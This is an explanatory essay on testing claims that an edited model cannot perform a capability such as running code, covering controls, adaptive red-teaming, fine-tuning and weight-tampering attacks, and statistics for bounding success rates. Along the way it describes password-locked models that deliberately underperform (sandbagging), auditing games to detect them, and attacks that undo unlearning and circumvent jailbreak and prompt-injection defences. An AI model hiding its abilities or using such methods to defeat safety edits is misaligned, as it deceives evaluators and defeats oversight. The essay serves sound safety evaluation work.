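Edits made after training and modules built during training need the same kind of test, because in both cases a developer claims that a deployed model can't do a particular thing. An evaluator has to try to disprove the claim and design the test so that failing to disprove it is informative.

### Writing down the claim

Before running anything, the evaluator should write down what the capability is, how the developer will deploy the model, what access and resources an attacker would have, and how much damage to other abilities is acceptable. Otherwise, the results are easy to rationalise. Someone who already knows that the edited model completes 7 per cent of the tasks can easily decide that 10 per cent is a reasonable limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering the criteria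 before any decision to deploy.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see only a model's text, those who also see its token probabilities, and those who have its weights. Testing an ablation switch requires another category, for customers who can fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. The paper assumes that attackers have plenty of computing power, because its aim is to find out whether a defence works, not how much computing power is needed to break it. That assumption suits a hosted model, but for released weights the evaluator has to specify a compute budget.

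Limits on damage are only as good as the number of tasks behind them. Suppose the edited and unedited models each complete 80 per cent of 100 ordinary tasks. The observed drop is zero, but at 95 per cent confidence the true drop could be as large as

1.645 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 percentage points. Ruling out a drop of more than 5 points takes about 350 tasks per model, or fewer if both models attempt the same ones.

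### Counting completed tasks

The main score should be the share of tasks that the model completes in a working harness. Call rates miss calls written as plain text, and prediction loss is a poor guide to whether programs run. For code execution, a task might be to remove duplicates from a 50,000-row spreadsheet and save the result, which a model can hardly do without running a program. The harness should run any program it can extract from a reply and return the output or error message. It should also allow as many turns as a customer's harness would, because a model whose first program crashes may have fixed it by the fourth turn.

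Automatic scoring can count tricks as successes, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. An attack can also supply the capability it is supposed to elicit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, and a prompt containing a French dictionary is not a reasonable test of French vocabulary. By the same standard, a prompt that contains the finished program doesn't show that the model can write it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by designing each attack to work on any question, so it can't contain the answer to a particular one.

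Whether to allow a programming manual is harder to decide, because it supplies some of the ability being tested, but a real attacker may well have one. Testers should allow it and give the same manual to the models used for comparison.

### Running the controls

A low score means little by itself. The evaluator should run the same tasks on several other models:

- the unedited model, to show that the tasks are feasible
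- the unedited model without an interpreter, to find tasks that it can complete without running code
- a model with random features ablated, at a strength that does the same damage to other abilities
- a model with an edit such as RMU, which doesn't try to locate the capability, again with matched damage
- a model that never trained on the capability, if the developer can afford one

In a hypothetical example, the switch lowers the completion rate from 80 to 10 per cent on coding tasks and from 75 to 70 per cent on other tasks. To match the damage to other tasks, the evaluator strengthens the random ablation until it also lowers their completion rate to 70 per cent, then measures the coding score. If that score is 74 per cent, choosing the right features accounts for most of the switch's effect. If it is 15 per cent, almost any edit of that size would have lowered the coding score about as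 much, and the developer has learned little about where the capability is.

The recovery attack needs the same controls. Proud and Fram's experiments with PISCES show why, since some models with random edits also resisted recovery.

Attacking a model that never trained on the capability shows how much the attack teaches rather than uncovers. The filtered models served this purpose in the GRAM experiments, but Roland and colleagues describe their fine-tuning budget as that of a limited adversary and expect that even a filtered model would partly recover with much more data. An evaluator should therefore try several budgets and compare the models' full recovery curves. Because this is expensive, the comparison will often use smaller models trained in the same way.

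### Showing that the attack works

An attack can fail because the off switch is robust or because the attack itself is too weak. Proud and Fram skipped recovery attacks on one of their edits because their attacks were too weak for a failure to be informative. Testers should therefore first try each attack on a model that they know still has the ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In their programming test, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. Testers then try to recover the hidden skill without the password. They can measure how much skill there was to recover by scoring the model with the password.

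On tasks with long answers, including programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. A model that programs like a much smaller one may therefore program well after fine-tuning on one example, and an evaluator who relied on ordinary prompts would badly underestimate it.

Elicitation often failed with demonstrations written by a weaker model, which left the score far below its ceiling however many there were. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise correct answers, but it made little progress in mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Training on subjects that weren't locked didn't help much. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked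 by later fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), used models whose hidden abilities were harder to unlock, and on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the ability. Any test in which the attacker could train the model should therefore include good demonstrations of the target task.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the exercise blind. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to work out which ones. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, when it was allowed to train them, it had classified two. Prompting was misleading because it sometimes improved ordinary models more than a model with a hidden ability.

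Training on one correct demonstration of the task fully restored the hidden ability in both locked models, but the team identified only one of them this way during the game. The other hid its ability on hacking exercises that require tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for tool-use tasks. A test of an agentic capability should include time for that setup.

The same training can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. On the hacking exercises, training on one demonstration raised the locked model's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. Some ordinary models gained 10 points on other tests. A gain after fine-tuning therefore needs to be compared with the gain in a control model.

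Password-locked models are imperfect stand-ins for an ablation switch. Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be unusually easy to unlock, and Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect theirs against jailbreaks. A sensible addition would be a weak switch of the same kind as the real one, such as the same edit at the lowest strength that stops the behaviour on ordinary prompts. If testers can't break the weak switch, they need a better attack before they continue.

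### Letting the testers adapt

Testers should know how the switch works and adapt their attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, some against jailbreaks and some against malicious instructions hidden in the data that a model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. On a benchmark for agents, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two defences that change the prompt, while an automated search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Of the 12 defences, circuit breaking is the most similar to an ablation switch.

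The test should include human attackers as well as automated ones. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, whose attacks succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks never worked.

A switch should be judged by its worst result across prompts, answer formats and training runs, including when attacks are combined. Kuo and colleagues found that on some smaller models, removing the refusal direction and supplying the start of the reply worked much better together than either did alone. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many attacks on weights in a single toolkit and measures how useful the model still is after each one, which matters because an attack that gets past a switch but ruins the model hasn't recovered much capability.

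The highest success rate among many attacks also tends to overstate the true rate, because it is partly luck. Suppose 50 different attacks each have a true success rate of 5 per cent, and testers try each one on 100 tasks. The highest observed rate will typically be about 10 per cent. Testers can correct for this by choosing the strongest attack on one set of tasks and then measuring its success rate on new ones.

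### Using training attacks to bound what prompts can do

Nobody can search all possible prompts, so Che and colleagues suggest using a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a building to withstand a much larger load than expected. If a switch withstands an attacker who can change the model's weights or activations, it will probably withstand one who can only write prompts.

They tested the idea on 65 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology, using eight unlearning methods at various strengths. Each copy faced five prompt attacks and six attacks on its weights or activations, which they call tampering. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 copies. Against a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers couldn't see, it did at least as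 well on 60. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. These are some of the results for the best copy from each method:

| Method | Biology accuracy, no attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

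A switch that survives fine-tuning has passed a demanding test of its resistance to prompts. Failing that test is much less informative. Representation rerouting failed badly under tampering, but prompts recovered almost none of the removed capability, so it might still be adequate in a hosted model. TAR withstood tampering best, but the edited model could barely write fluently.

The bound is only an empirical pattern. It failed for 5 of the 65 copies with the private attack, and on the unedited model the best prompt attack scored higher than any tampering. All the unlearned copies came from one model and the test was multiple choice, so tampering may be a less reliable guide to what a determined customer could do over fifty turns with a custom harness. A test of a hosted switch should therefore use tampering only to supplement adaptive prompting.

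### What zero successes mean

Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, after n failures and no successes,

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At a success rate of 1 per cent, someone who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and ruling out 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

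These figures require independent attempts, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 templates, ten versions of each and ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 158, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9 per cent. If all versions of a template behave identically, only 30 attempts count and the limit is about 10 per cent. Kaur treats the formula as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

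The evaluator also has to say what counts as an attempt. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, where Anthropic reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per reply, which is the rate users would experience.

An average rate also hides the few prompts that may work nearly every time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extract more information by estimating, for each prompt, the probability p that it elicits the behaviour, even if no sampled reply has shown it. For a tool call in the official format, the probability of the opening token gives a good first estimate. The chance of at least one success over n prompts is

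1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from the few prompts with the largest p. Jones and colleagues found that, for the worst prompt in a sample, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the sample size. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.0001. Extending the line gives about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000. Testers can therefore estimate the risk of failures at a larger scale even when a test produces no successes.

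Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which fails for an attacker who adapts, because they don't sample prompts at random.

For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last result. If ten campaigns by separate teams all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 per cent.

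Controls make failed campaigns more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks a weak switch and q₀ the chance that it breaks a strong one. After n failures,

odds that the switch is weak = prior odds × ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose the campaign succeeds against weak switches at rate q₁ and against sound ones at rate q₀. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, each failure divides the odds that the switch is weak by nine. If q₀ is 0.85, each failure divides them by only 1.5, because the campaign succeeds almost as often against sound switches as against weak ones. q₁ alone therefore doesn't show how good a test is. The evaluator can estimate q₁ from a deliberately weak switch and q₀ from a model that was never trained on the capability.

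This also lets testers set the pass mark by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If approving a weak switch would be 100 times as bad as rejecting a strong one, they should approve a switch only if the odds that it is weak are at most 1 to 100. When the odds start even, two failed campaigns lower them to 1 to 81 and three lower them to 1 to 729, so three are enough.

That answer is only as accurate as the estimates of q₁ and q₀. If campaigns succeed in nine of ten trials on one control and one of ten on the other, the true rates could still be about 0.56 and 0.44. A failed campaign would then provide almost no evidence. The real switch may also have a different weakness from the control's, one that these campaigns would be unlikely to find.

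### Testing what customers will use, and retesting it

The final measurements should use the same weights, number format, system prompt, sampling settings and serving code as the deployment. Rounding to a lower-precision format can undo a small edit or hide a successful attack. An edit made in the serving code works only where that code runs, so a provider with several serving systems has to check all of them. For released weights, the evaluator should test the compressed versions that people are likely to make, and should score attacks at full precision too.

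The model needs a new test after every update. A clamp value that is low for one version may be neutral for the next, because further training can shift the usual activity along that direction. A guardrail that reads activations could fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues tested this by continuing to train two small models behind their guardrail, and accuracy on the forbidden questions stayed at or below 0.25 per cent. This result is encouraging, but larger updates could change the activations more. The model also needs retesting when it gets new tools or harness features, because they change what it can do with its remaining abilities.

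The retest should include new attacks and tasks that haven't been used before. If the developer has tuned the switch against last year's attacks, repeating them will mainly show that the tuning worked.

### An example plan for code execution

Suppose a developer wants to offer a version of its model that can't run code. The developer could withhold the interpreter from customers who use its harness, so the plan concerns customers who use their own harness. The capability to be removed is completing a task that requires running a program the model wrote. The evaluator keeps only tasks that the unedited model completes with an interpreter and never without one, and sets aside 200 of them for the final measurements.

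The damage limits are the same for every deployment. The edited model may lose at most 5 percentage points each on explaining code, mathematics without tools, web search and ordinary writing, with at least 350 tasks per category. The plan's numbers are illustrative, and a developer should adjust them according to how much harm running code could do.

| | Hosted | Hosted with customer fine-tuning | Released weights |
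|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Prompts, a custom harness, and token probabilities if the service returns them | The same, plus up to 1,000 training examples | Everything |
| Ordinary use | 3,000 independent attempts | 3,000 attempts after harmless training | Measured, but not part of the pass mark |
| Attacks | Ten separate campaigns of 40 hours | Ten campaigns, each including training on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples | Fine-tuning and direct edits at increasing budgets |
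| Main comparison | A deliberately weak switch | The same, and a never-trained model given the same examples | A never-trained model under the same attacks |
| Pass mark | No successes in ordinary use, and at most 4 of the 200 reserved tasks under the best attack | No successes in ordinary use, and at most 12 of the 200 under the best attack | Recovering half of the unedited score takes at least 90% as many examples as teaching the never-trained model |

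If the hosted model has no successes in 3,000 attempts, its success rate in ordinary use is below about 0.1 per cent. If the best attack completes 4 of 200 tasks, its true success rate is below 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That mark is strict because one customer who finds a working method can share it with all the others. The odds calculation requires fewer than ten campaigns, so running ten leaves some room for error in q₁ and q₀.

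The provider leaves the edit on while customers train. The limit of 12 tasks keeps the true rate below 10 per cent. It is looser because the provider can also test each customer's model before serving it. If the switch fails only with 1,000 examples, the provider could lower the maximum to 100 examples and repeat the test. If the never-trained model also exceeds the limit after the same training, a better switch won't solve the problem, because the examples alone are enough to teach the skill.

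For released weights, a fixed limit on completed tasks would be meaningless without a limit on the attacker's effort. The pass mark therefore compares the effort needed to recover the skill with the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, undoing RMU took only about 15 per cent as many steps as bringing a filtered model to the same level, so RMU would fail a similar mark, while their gradient-masking method would pass. The attacks must include direct edits to the weights as well as training, and the switch fails if any attack reaches the same score with less effort than teaching the skill. If the developer can't train even a small model without the capability, the evaluator can still report how many examples recovery took, but can't say whether the switch removed the skill or only hid it.
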